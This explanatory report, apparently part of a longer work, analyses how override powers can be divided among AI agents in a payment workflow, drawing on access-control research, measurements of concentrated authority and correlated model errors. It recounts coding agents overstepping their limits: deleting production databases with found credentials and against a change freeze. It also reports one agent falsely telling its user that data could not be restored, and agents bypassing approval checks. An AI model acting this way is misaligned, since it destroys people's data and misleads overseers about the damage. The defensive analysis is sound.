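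Povey says an administrator can respond to a user who has acted inappropriately by explaining the mistake, punishing the user, or withdrawing the privilege. For an agent, only withdrawing the privilege is sure to work, because it doesn't depend on how the agent reacts, but it comes too late to prevent the first wrong payment. The company should therefore limit in advance what an agent can do with an override, for example to one small payment or to changes the company can reverse. It could require several parties to approve larger payments. It should also name a person who answers for the agent's use of the override, since that person can still be disciplined.

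### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these powers compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

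Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that halted the system after it sent a payment but before it recorded the payment would arguably not leave it in a safe state. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and the setting, and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

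These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2, 2028. Paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use, so the invoice company would probably be free to decide who can stop its agents.

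## Why is it risky for one agent to hold full override?

The Checker examines every payment, so a designer at the invoice company might want it to step in whenever another agent goes wrong. The simplest way to allow this is to give the Checker full override, which covers every protected thing, including the safety rules, the other agents' permissions and the logs. The Checker could then stop a bad payment, correct a supplier's record or replace a hijacked Payer without waiting for anyone.

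The argument against doing this has four steps:

1. Any agent can make mistakes, believe false information or come under an attacker's control.
2. An agent with full override needs nobody else's consent.
3. One failure in that agent is therefore enough to cause serious harm.
4. The agent can also disable the checks and alter the records that would reveal the failure.

People worried about concentrated power long before computers existed. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) quotes James Madison's 1788 warning against the "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department".

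### From three agents to one

Under the company's matrix, a payment to a false account goes through only if the Planner, the Checker and the Payer all do their part. These three agents form a *minimal sufficient coalition*, which is a group that can bring about an outcome but couldn't if any member left. The duty officer isn't a member, because the payment goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

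With full override, the Checker can write the request in the Planner's place, approve it, and use the payment tool in the Payer's place. It can also raise the €10,000 cap and lift a stop that the duty officer has imposed. The table lists the minimal sufficient coalitions for four outcomes (an illustration):

| Outcome | Under the company's matrix | If the Checker has full override |
|---|---|---|
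| Money goes to a false account | Planner + Checker + Payer | Checker alone |
| A false account number enters shared memory | Researcher + Memory keeper | Researcher + Memory keeper, or Checker alone |
| The payment cap rises | both duty officers | both duty officers, or Checker alone |
| A payment disappears from the log | nobody can do this | Checker alone |

The designer wanted the Checker to prevent bad payments, but the Checker could already refuse any request it distrusted. A right to stop approved payments would have covered most of the remaining cases. Nearly everything else that full override adds is the power to cause actions rather than stop them.

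The table counts all the parties that take part, whether or not they mean any harm. In the invoice fraud, one false entry misled the Planner, Checker and Payer, who all acted in good faith. Needing three agents gives the company three chances to stop the payment, although a single error can still get past all three. Full override removes the two chances that don't depend on the Checker.

The count also has to include powers that people rarely use. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor, includes every power to update, recover, override or disable part of a system. In a model of the vendor's own protocol, the ordinary route to an action needed five separately controlled parties, but replacing a certificate reduced the number to three. The invoice company has a similar shortcut if one administrator can edit the matrix alone, since she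 could give herself all three agents' permissions even if the Checker no longer had full override.

### How well the argument holds up

The fact that agents can fail is a reason not to give one agent full override, but it also applies to a human duty officer. The Checker is a particularly poor choice to hold full override because its job is to read what other agents have written. An attacker who can get a sentence into an invoice has a fair chance of getting the Checker to read it.

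By definition, an agent with full override doesn't need consent, but this applies only inside the company's own system. The bank might still refuse the payment. A more common problem is that an agent has this power but nobody has called it full override. Wu and colleagues point out that adding a second component provides no separation if one party can change the component's rule, create all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it. A Checker that could edit the payment tool's rules would therefore hold most of the power of full override, even if the matrix listed only "write" for it.

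One failure can cause serious harm if nobody can undo it in time. This is more likely with payments than with changes to supplier records, and a company can reduce the risk by making more actions reversible.

The danger to the company's records is the easiest to avoid. Wu and colleagues separate the power to cause an action from the power to produce, preserve or suppress the official account of it. A company that insists on one very powerful agent should at least keep the log out of that agent's reach, as Jing's design does for every agent.

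### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent deleted it even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and the agent's instructions required human approval before it went any further.

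The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. The agent may have invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, Lemkin had relied on the agent that caused the damage to tell him how bad it was. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future.

Most of the published detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which Masad expected to rule out such deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The freeze had been an instruction that nothing outside the agent enforced, whereas separate databases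 limit what the agent can reach.

A similar incident in 2026 is easier to analyze because both the customer and the service provider published accounts. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the deletion took nine seconds. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, though this one fits the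 events.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, and Crane wrote that they were gone, but Railway kept other copies offsite and recovered the data. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that direct deletions now have the 48-hour delay too.

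A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, blames the permissions rather than the agent. It reports that the token was meant only for managing website domains, but that Railway gave every token full permissions. Abdelwahab disputes the last point, saying that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Both accept that the token allowed far more than the work required. With a narrower token, the agent's same wrong guess would not have deleted anything.

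Neither agent held full override over a team of other agents, so these cases support only part of the argument. They show that one agent's mistake can cause serious damage when nobody else has to consent. In the PocketOS case, the damage extended to the customer's view of its backups, and recovery depended on copies that the token couldn't delete. Nobody had decided to let the agent delete the database. It gained that permission by reading a credential in a file, so an accurate access matrix would have to include every credential that an agent can find.

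### How AuthorityLens measures concentrated power

A company can't tell from the names of its roles or settings how concentrated power is. *AuthorityLens*, a preprint released in September 2026, starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's work folder. It then finds the minimal sufficient coalitions for each outcome, which are the groups that can cause that outcome only if every member takes part. Agents may come and go while a system runs, so the method considers every situation that the system's settings allow.

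Let *X* be the list of outcomes and *Y* the outcomes on it that at least one coalition can bring about. For an outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition that can bring it about. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes party *p*. If there is no such coalition, 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) counts as 0. The three measures are:

- System Authority, the share of outcomes that the system can bring about: *v* = |*Y*| / |*X*|
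- Authority Separation, the average number of parties an outcome needs: *m̄* = (1 / |*Y*|) × Σ *m*(*x*), summed over *Y*
- Principal Authority, the power of one party: *a*(*p*) = (1 / |*X*|) × Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), summed over *X*

A party scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 1/3 if it needs two. It scores nothing for joining a group that could have brought about the outcome without it.

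For the invoice company's four outcomes, giving the Checker full override has these effects (an illustration):

| Measure | Company's matrix | Checker has full override |
|---|---|---|
| System Authority | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Authority Separation | (3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2.33 | 1 |
| Checker's Principal Authority | (1/3)/4 = 0.08 | 1 |
| Payer's Principal Authority | (1/3)/4 = 0.08 | 0 |

The Payer drops to zero even though it keeps the payment tool, because the Checker no longer needs the Payer to make an improper payment, and the Payer still can't make one without the Checker.

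Chen and colleagues applied the measures to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. They tested 13 configurations against 599 outcomes, which ranged from reading private files to deploying software. Each outcome had a strict definition. For example, replacing a password or key counted only if the new one worked and the old one no longer did. The researchers inspected the software's source code and ran experiments in simulated environments.

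### What the measurements found

In the results table, "model review" means a second language model must approve actions, and the last column shows the main agent's Principal Authority.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Outcomes one party can bring about alone | Average parties needed | Main agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
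| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.69 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 2.67 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 | 0.121 |
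| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 1.95 | 0.071 |

In Codex, restricted actions need approval from the user in Ask mode and from a reviewing model called the Guardian in Auto mode. Full Access removes the approval step. It made only two more outcomes on the list possible, changing a password and activating a user group, but it raised the share of outcomes the main agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. As a result, 279 outcomes no longer needed a second party's consent.

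OpenCode's main agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes alone in Plan mode as in Build mode. Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still run system commands and pass work to other agents. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command tool, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. If the invoice company forbids the Planner to use the payment tool, it should also check whether the Planner has any other way to send money.

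Model review in Gemini added a required party to nearly every outcome without making any outcome impossible. In Default mode, 473 outcomes needed the main agent, the user and the reviewing model. The exceptions were 11 outcomes that the agent could complete before the review.

A reviewer may also be able to do more than review. Codex's Guardian has a "read-only" profile, yet it could bring about 134 outcomes on its own. Most only involved reading, but 27 changed the state of something other than an ordinary file, such as a database the Guardian could reach through an open connection. The invoice company's Checker might have similar powers if its tools can do more than its row in the matrix shows.

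Checks on individual commands also gave less protection than they appeared to. The researchers found ways for the main agent in Codex to delete files inside its work folder without the approval that the command normally requires. Outside the folder, the operating-system sandbox blocked the deletions, so the agent still needed the reviewer. OpenCode has no such sandbox around its commands, and there the agent could avoid the user's approval altogether. This agrees with Jing's tests, in which a sandbox stopped most of the attacks that had passed the other checks. The researchers reported the weaknesses privately to both developers, but neither had confirmed them by the time of publication.

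### Copied authority and divided authority

Adding an agent can copy authority, so that the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, or divide it, so that an action now needs both agents. Chen and colleagues call these *authority replication* and *authority separation*.

Helper agents often had as much authority as the main agent. In Codex, eligible helpers inherited the main agent's permissions and had the same score. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. Gemini's helpers varied more. One matched the main agent in most modes, another was mostly limited to reading files, and a third could bring about none of the outcomes.

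Copied authority is easy to overlook because it leaves the system-wide averages unchanged. If the Checker had full override and created three helpers with the same permissions, Authority Separation would still be 1. But four agents could then each empty the company's account, and an attacker would need to hijack only one of them.

Even an ordinary gate gets weaker when a company duplicates the agent that holds it. Suppose the company starts a second Checker to clear a backlog and lets either Checker approve a request. A payment still needs three agents, but a hijacked Planner can now send its request to whichever Checker is easier to fool. Requiring both to approve would add protection but wouldn't clear the backlog any faster.

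### What the numbers leave out

AuthorityLens measures what could happen, but not how likely or harmful it would be. It gives every outcome the same weight, so reading a harmless file counts as much as deploying software to customers. A company could therefore have a reassuring average even if one agent could make payments alone. The company should look up the coalitions for its most dangerous actions before looking at any average.

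The measure also treats every required reviewer as equal. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would refuse a harmful action. The researchers note that people accept most of the permission requests they receive. The measure doesn't count a party that can only stop an action, because the action doesn't need that party's decision. The invoice company's duty officer would therefore add nothing to Authority Separation for payments.

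Finally, the researchers may have missed some ways to bring about an outcome. A missed route can only make a system look less capable than it is, or its actions look harder to carry out alone than they are. The results also apply to particular versions of products that change often.

### When might full override be worth the risk?

Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the power one party holds with the consequences of the action, rather than treating that party's power as unacceptable in itself. This leaves room for several reasonable objections to dividing that power.

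Speed is the most practical reason to give one agent full override. If the Payer starts sending money to a fraudster at night, the company can't wait for three agents and a sleeping manager to agree. But stopping the Payer requires only a right to stop. Emergencies that require a payment are harder. For those it can foresee, the company can grant a narrow power in advance, such as permission to make one small payment to a known supplier. In an emergency nobody foresaw, only an agent with very broad permissions might be able to act in time. A company could reasonably accept the risk of granting them if delay would kill people, but that risk is hard to justify just to avoid a late fee. Speed also makes mistakes worse. Deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to intervene.

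Another objection is that dividing authority blurs responsibility. When three agents have handled a payment, each agent's owner can blame the others, and each agent may check less carefully because it relies on the others to catch mistakes. The company can reduce this problem by assigning each agent a different check. The Memory keeper would be responsible for the account number and the Checker for whether the request matches the records, so the log would show whose check had failed. Full override doesn't guarantee clear responsibility either. In the PocketOS case, one agent acted alone, and people still disagreed about whether to blame the agent, those who configured it or Railway. The company needs to name a responsible person under either arrangement.

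Someone must still have the final say, or a disagreement could block the team indefinitely. For payments, the rule can be to refuse whenever the parties disagree, but this works only where doing nothing is reasonably safe. Elsewhere, different parties can have the final say on different questions. The duty officer might decide whether to stop a payment, while the finance director decides whether a new supplier is genuine. Someone must also be able to change the whole arrangement, and in most companies that is ultimately the owners. They can keep that power for themselves, out of the agents' reach, and use it rarely.

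The hardest objection to answer is that one reliable agent may do better than several poor ones. Replacing an excellent Checker with three weak agents would make things worse if all three believed the same false invoices, or if any one of them could approve a payment alone. But the company can also divide power by keeping the excellent Checker and requiring another party's consent as well. The second party might wrongly refuse some honest payments, but it can't release a payment that the Checker has refused. Requiring extra consent could still backfire if the Checker became less careful because it had a partner.

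A good record in ordinary work is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave under attack. The Checker might judge 10,000 normal invoices correctly and still obey a sentence that a fraudster wrote to mislead it. If the Checker held full override, that one mistake would be enough to let the fraudster take the money and erase the record of the payment.

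## Can override be divided so that no agent can use it alone?

The invoice company can keep its excellent Checker without giving it full override. It can require two or more parties for each override, as its matrix already does for changes to the safety rules. Software can reliably enforce this split but can't ensure that the second party judges independently, which is the harder problem when both parties are AI agents.

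### Separation of duty, from paper to software

Offices divided the work of making a payment among several people long before they had computers. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a company where one clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check, so all three would have to collude to commit fraud.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson made this practice central to commercial computer security. In their scheme, users can't edit important data directly. They can only run certified procedures, and a list specifies who may run each procedure and on which data. A security officer certifies that the list keeps conflicting duties apart, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. In the invoice team, the list would let the Planner write requests, the Checker approve them and the Payer make payments.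 Whoever certifies the payment tool couldn't use it to make payments.

A list fixed in advance is rigid. A clerk should be able to prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, provided she never does both for the same voucher. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposes allowing this by keeping a history with each item. A new voucher lists the steps it requires and the role that may perform each one. As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles, and the system refuses anyone whose name is already on the voucher.

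A payment request could work the same way (an illustration):

| Stage | Prepare | Approve | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request | any Planner | any Checker | any Payer |
| After two steps | agent 12 | agent 31 | any Payer |

Even if agent 12 also has the Payer's role, it can't pay this request. The history stays short because a request goes through only a few steps. A bank account may have thousands of entries, so in Sandhu's design the account changes only as a side effect of a step on a voucher. The company needs that rule too, because an officer who could send money without a request could bypass every check on requests.

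When programs make the decisions, Sandhu also wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue, with no programmer able to modify all three. Others had argued that a single program might as well do all three steps. For the invoice company, Sandhu's rule means that no one person should be able to edit the instructions of all three agents (the Planner, the Checker and the Payer), even if the agents are properly separated while they run.

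Separation of duty was already in commercial use. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible version of separation of duty, although it met neither the US government's criteria for secure systems nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

### Static and dynamic forms

In 1997, Richard Simon and Mary Ellen Zurko distinguished several forms of separation. *Static* separation restricts which roles a party may ever hold, while *dynamic* separation restricts how it uses them. Four of the forms would affect the invoice team as follows (an illustration):

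| Form | Rule | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No agent may hold both the Planner's and the Checker's role | Only one of the two jobs |
| Simple dynamic | An agent may hold both but not use them at the same time | Write a request in the morning and approve it in the afternoon |
| Object-based | An agent may not act twice on the same request | Write one request and approve another |
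| History-based | An agent may not perform every step on the same request | Write and approve a request that another agent pays |

Simple dynamic separation is nearly useless here, because an agent that starts a new run for each task can switch roles between runs. History-based separation in this form lets an agent approve its own request. The company should use either static or object-based separation.

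Static separation is easier with agents than with office staff. A small office may have to let a clerk fill in for an absent supervisor, but the company can start another Checker in seconds. That also makes the rule easy to satisfy in form only, because one model running under two names counts as two agents.

Rules about pairs of roles may also allow more than a company expects. If the only rule is that no agent may be both Planner and Checker, one agent could be both Planner and Payer, and it would need only the Checker's help to make a false payment. In 2007, Ninghui Li, Mahesh Tripunitara and Ziad Bizri studied policies that state the required number of parties directly. For a set of permissions *P* and a number *k*, such a policy requires that

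no group of fewer than *k* parties together holds every permission in *P*.

The company could set *P* = {write request, approve, pay} and *k* = 3. Checking such a policy is computationally hard in general, but checking that no party holds too many roles from a given set is easy. A company can therefore choose role limits that guarantee the policy and check those instead. If it has only five agents, it can check every group of agents directly.

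The policy protects only the permissions in *P*. If an officer can release a payment without the Checker's approval, {write request, release, pay} is another route to the same outcome and needs its own policy. AuthorityLens helps here because it identifies coalitions by starting from the outcome and counting the parties on each route.

### Approval by *k* of *n* parties

A company can also require several parties to approve the same step. Under *k-of-n* approval, any *k* of the *n* eligible parties are enough. Sandhu's notation supports this with weighted votes. For example, releasing a refused payment could take three votes, where the finance director has two and each duty officer has one. The director would then need one officer to agree, while three officers could release the payment without her. Nobody can release a payment alone as long as each person has fewer votes than the number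 required.

The payment tool can enforce the rule in two ways. With *multiple keys*, each approver signs the exact payment with its own secret key, and the tool pays only if it finds *k* valid signatures from different registered approvers. The signatures also show who approved. Each signature should work only once, like the approvals in Jing's corrected gate.

With a *split key*, the tool recognizes one key, but no approver has all of it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three officers should be able to use it. The company picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as

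*f*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x*,

and gives the officers the points *f*(1) = 49, *f*(2) = 56 and *f*(3) = 63. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point lies on countless lines, so it doesn't determine the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all. For *k* officers, the company uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

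The weakness of splitting a key into shares is that the computer that combines them briefly holds the whole key. *Threshold signatures* avoid this by letting each party produce part of a signature without revealing its share. Multiple keys are simpler and leave a better record, so they suit the invoice company. Under either method, an administrator who can register new approvers or issue new shares without anyone else's approval can get around the requirement.

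The choice of *k* and *n* affects errors and delays. Suppose each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, wrongly refuses 5% of good ones and is available 99% of the time, and that these errors and absences are all independent. The table below compares the rules when every available approver votes. Its two error columns assume that nobody is absent.

| Approvals needed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Enough approvers available |
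|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 98.0% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 99.97% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% | 97.0% |

Under a two-of-two rule, a bad request passes only if both approvers err, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. Under a two-of-three rule, it passes if at least two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The third approver therefore nearly triples the rate of wrong approvals, but cuts the time without enough approvers from about 174 hours a year to less than three.

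The number of approvals needed should depend on what the override does. Requiring two out of two parties to approve is reasonable for releasing a refused payment or raising the €10,000 cap, because waiting is usually safer than a wrong approval. Two out of three is better when delay would be harmful. One party should normally be able to stop a suspicious payment alone, because waiting for a second vote would give a fraudster more time.

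### What happens when approvers make the same mistakes

Independence accounts for most of the benefit. If two approvers have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both approve a bad request is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The first term is the risk if the approvers err independently, and the second is the risk added by shared mistakes. With *p* = 5% and *ρ* = 0.5, the total is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. The second approver therefore roughly halves the risk, whereas an independent one would divide it by 20. A rule requiring two of three approvals would also let through at least 2.6% of bad requests, because any two approvers who err together are enough to approve one.

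If all three approvers use the same model provider, a single outage there also stops all three, and availability falls from 99.97% towards 99%.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that for this reason two AI agents give weaker protection than two people. Approval by several parties works because reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots and fall for the same hostile text. Gekker and colleagues recommend against relying on one agent's review of another as a main security measure. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services. They report no measurements on this point, but other researchers do.

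*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for models being from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

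These figures show that models share misconceptions, but not how often two models fail on the same question, which is what matters when the only choices are to approve or refuse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two approvers each wrongly approved 5% of bad requests, and their errors had the same correlation, both would approve about 2.9% of bad requests.

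Adding more approvers soon stops helping. If *n* judges have an average error correlation *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how pairs of sentences were related. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had been independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so results might be better for payments with clear records.

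Several studies also found that panels hardly beat their best member, and sometimes do worse. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. These results count against shared approval less than they seem to, because two poor judges can outvote a good one in a majority vote, but not if the company requires both approvers to agree.

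None of these studies included an attacker, which is a more serious limitation. They measured ordinary mistakes, but a fraudster would look for text that fools both approvers at once, so the approvers' errors could be much more correlated under attack.

### When agents approve their own requests through one another

Two agents can follow every separation rule and still provide only one judgment. Suppose the Checker asks the Planner whether a request is correct and approves it because the Planner says yes. Both agents' names appear in the history, but only the Planner judged the request. Much the same happens if the Checker reads the Planner's summary instead of the invoice.

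Two agents can also trade approvals. If agent 12 approves all of agent 31's requests and agent 31 approves all of agent 12's, neither ever approves its own request. A single instruction injected into a message they both read could make them do this, even if neither intends fraud.

A rule that works well among people can create another loophole among agents. Sandhu wanted offices to be able to change the name on a completed step. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and nobody else can approve it, a clerk can take responsibility for the preparation so that the supervisor can approve it. Nash and Poland compared a similar procedure to crossing out one signature and adding another. The clerk has a reason to check the voucher before signing, because she will have to answer for it, but an agent has no such reason. The invoice company should make a new agent prepare the request from the beginning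 instead of changing the name on the completed one.

The company can close most of these loopholes by counting the parties that control the agents rather than the agents. Two agents should count as one party if the same person can rewrite the instructions of both, or if one agent created the other. The gate should choose the approver at random, so that a hijacked Planner can't pick a hijacked Checker to approve its requests. If one of ten Checkers were hijacked, each request would have a 10% chance of reaching it.

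The gate should also limit how often an agent may resubmit a refused request. If two approvers let through 2.6% of bad requests and each attempt were an independent trial, a fraudster would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 27 attempts. If the approvers were also independent of each other, it would take 277.

### Which second approver adds the most protection?

Using a different model is the easiest change, but the evidence for it is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If each model made errors 5% of the time, pairing models from different families would reduce the share of cases that both get wrong from about 2.8% to 1.9%. In Kohli's tests, however, the family made little difference, and the three pairs with the highest correlations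 each combined models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers as between Google's Gemini models.

They found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The correlation was 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. If approvals followed these averages, a leading model and a small one would both accept about 4.8% of bad requests, and two leading models about 5.5%. The mixed pair would also refuse about 40% of good requests, compared with 17% for the two leading models. Few companies would accept that many wrong refusals for such a small gain.

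Giving approvers different information probably matters more than using different models. In the invoice fraud, the Checker compared the request with a false account number in shared memory, and any other model would have found the same match. An approver who phoned the supplier on a known number could have caught the fraud. The studies above gave every model the same material, so they don't show how much separate information would reduce the correlation. The argument for separate information rests on Gekker and colleagues' point about what reviewers know and on how this fraud works.

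A fixed-rule check fails for different reasons than a language model. It can't follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, because it only compares values. It may still rely on the same bad data as the model, so it should compare the account number with the bank's record of earlier payments or another source that the agents can't write to.

Letting approvers discuss a case before they vote is less promising. *SLMJury* found that no debate among models did better than its strongest member alone. Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. The company should have each approver decide without seeing the other's verdict.

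Human approvers are more independent of the agents than other approvers are, though not completely independent of one another. Kohli estimates that ten human judgments on the sentence tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. People can also call a supplier or ask a colleague, and they can be held accountable for their decisions.

### Approval fatigue

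A human approver helps only if they read the requests. Gekker and colleagues warn that people could spend much of their time authorizing actions they didn't initiate, which would make reviewer fatigue and automatic approval a systemic risk. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that many users lack the security knowledge that alerts require, so they either approve risky actions blindly or overreact to harmless ones.

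Suppose two AI approvers together let through 2.6% of bad requests, and an officer must also approve every payment. If the officer independently misses 5% of the bad requests that remain, 0.13% of all bad requests get through, rising to 1.3% if the officer is overloaded and misses half. At three minutes per payment, reviewing 2,000 payments a month would take the officer 100 hours.

The evidence for approver fatigue is thinner than warnings about it suggest. The hospital logs from Porto and Norway show that people click through warnings and fall behind with reviews, but not how many bad requests a tired approver misses. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue either, because careful approvers would also accept most requests if nearly all were harmless. The company can measure the problem by occasionally adding test requests that should be refused but would do no harm if approved, and counting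 how many the officer catches.

The company could reduce the officer's load by asking the officer only when the two AI approvers disagree. With 5% error rates and a correlation of 0.5, the approvers would both refuse 92.6% of bad requests, disagree on 4.8%, and both accept the remaining 2.6%, which would never reach the officer. The company should therefore also send the officer a random sample of the payments both agents approved, and every payment above a certain amount.

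### L3M: a system built on separated duties

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent system whose basic design separates duties. No party that can write an action may also authorize it, and no process that can read private data may also send it out.

Software builds are the clearest example. An agent may edit a Makefile, which contains instructions for building a program, but it can't run its version until a human has read and approved the file. Any later edit cancels the approval, as in Jing's corrected gate. In a longer build, one agent writes and compiles a program, and another runs it without being able to change it. An attacker who hijacks the first agent can change the program, but nobody runs it until someone hands it to the second agent. However, compiling can also run code, so that stage needs its own sandbox.

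No agent in L3M can grant itself permissions. A new agent's permissions cannot exceed those of the agent that creates it, and the system refuses a request for more rather than reducing it. The developers wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved properties of many individual checks but did not prove that the whole system is safe.

Separating private data from network access would also suit the invoice team. In L3M, one agent can read a private project but has no network access, while another can search the web but can't see the project. The two communicate only by letter. If each letter has a fixed length of *k* bytes, its contents can reveal at most 8*k* bits of the private material, however much the second agent sends out. The timing and number of letters could reveal more, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the total. The company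 could similarly let the Planner, which knows confidential prices, write to suppliers only through short, fixed forms.

By default, L3M requires a review of any action it can neither undo nor confine in advance. A reviewing model with no tools reads the proposed action and the agent's reason, then judges whether the action is safe or risky. The agent can withdraw the action, defend it or choose a safer one. If they still disagree after another round, a human decides. If no human is present, L3M refuses the action unless the user has told it otherwise. When the user hasn't set up a smaller model as reviewer, the agent's own model reviews the action. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that such a reviewer hardly counts as a second party. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as additional protection and rely on the permissions to set the real boundary.

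L3M separates duties among agents, but one human can still write the initial permissions and give a single agent access to both private data and the network. Similarly, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book by Goujon (2026), splits proposing, deciding, issuing and verifying an action among different layers, but the deciding layer can widen the set of authorized actions on its own. A company that wants to divide override completely has to require two people at this top level too.

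The published tests of L3M measured how much work agents completed and what review cost. They did not include attacks. The researchers gave agents 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each, and used Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer:

| Set-up | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
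| L3M with system commands, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with system commands and review, disagreements refused | 43.2% |
| L3M with system commands and review, disagreements approved | 40.5% |
| L3M with only reversible or confined tools | 27.0% |

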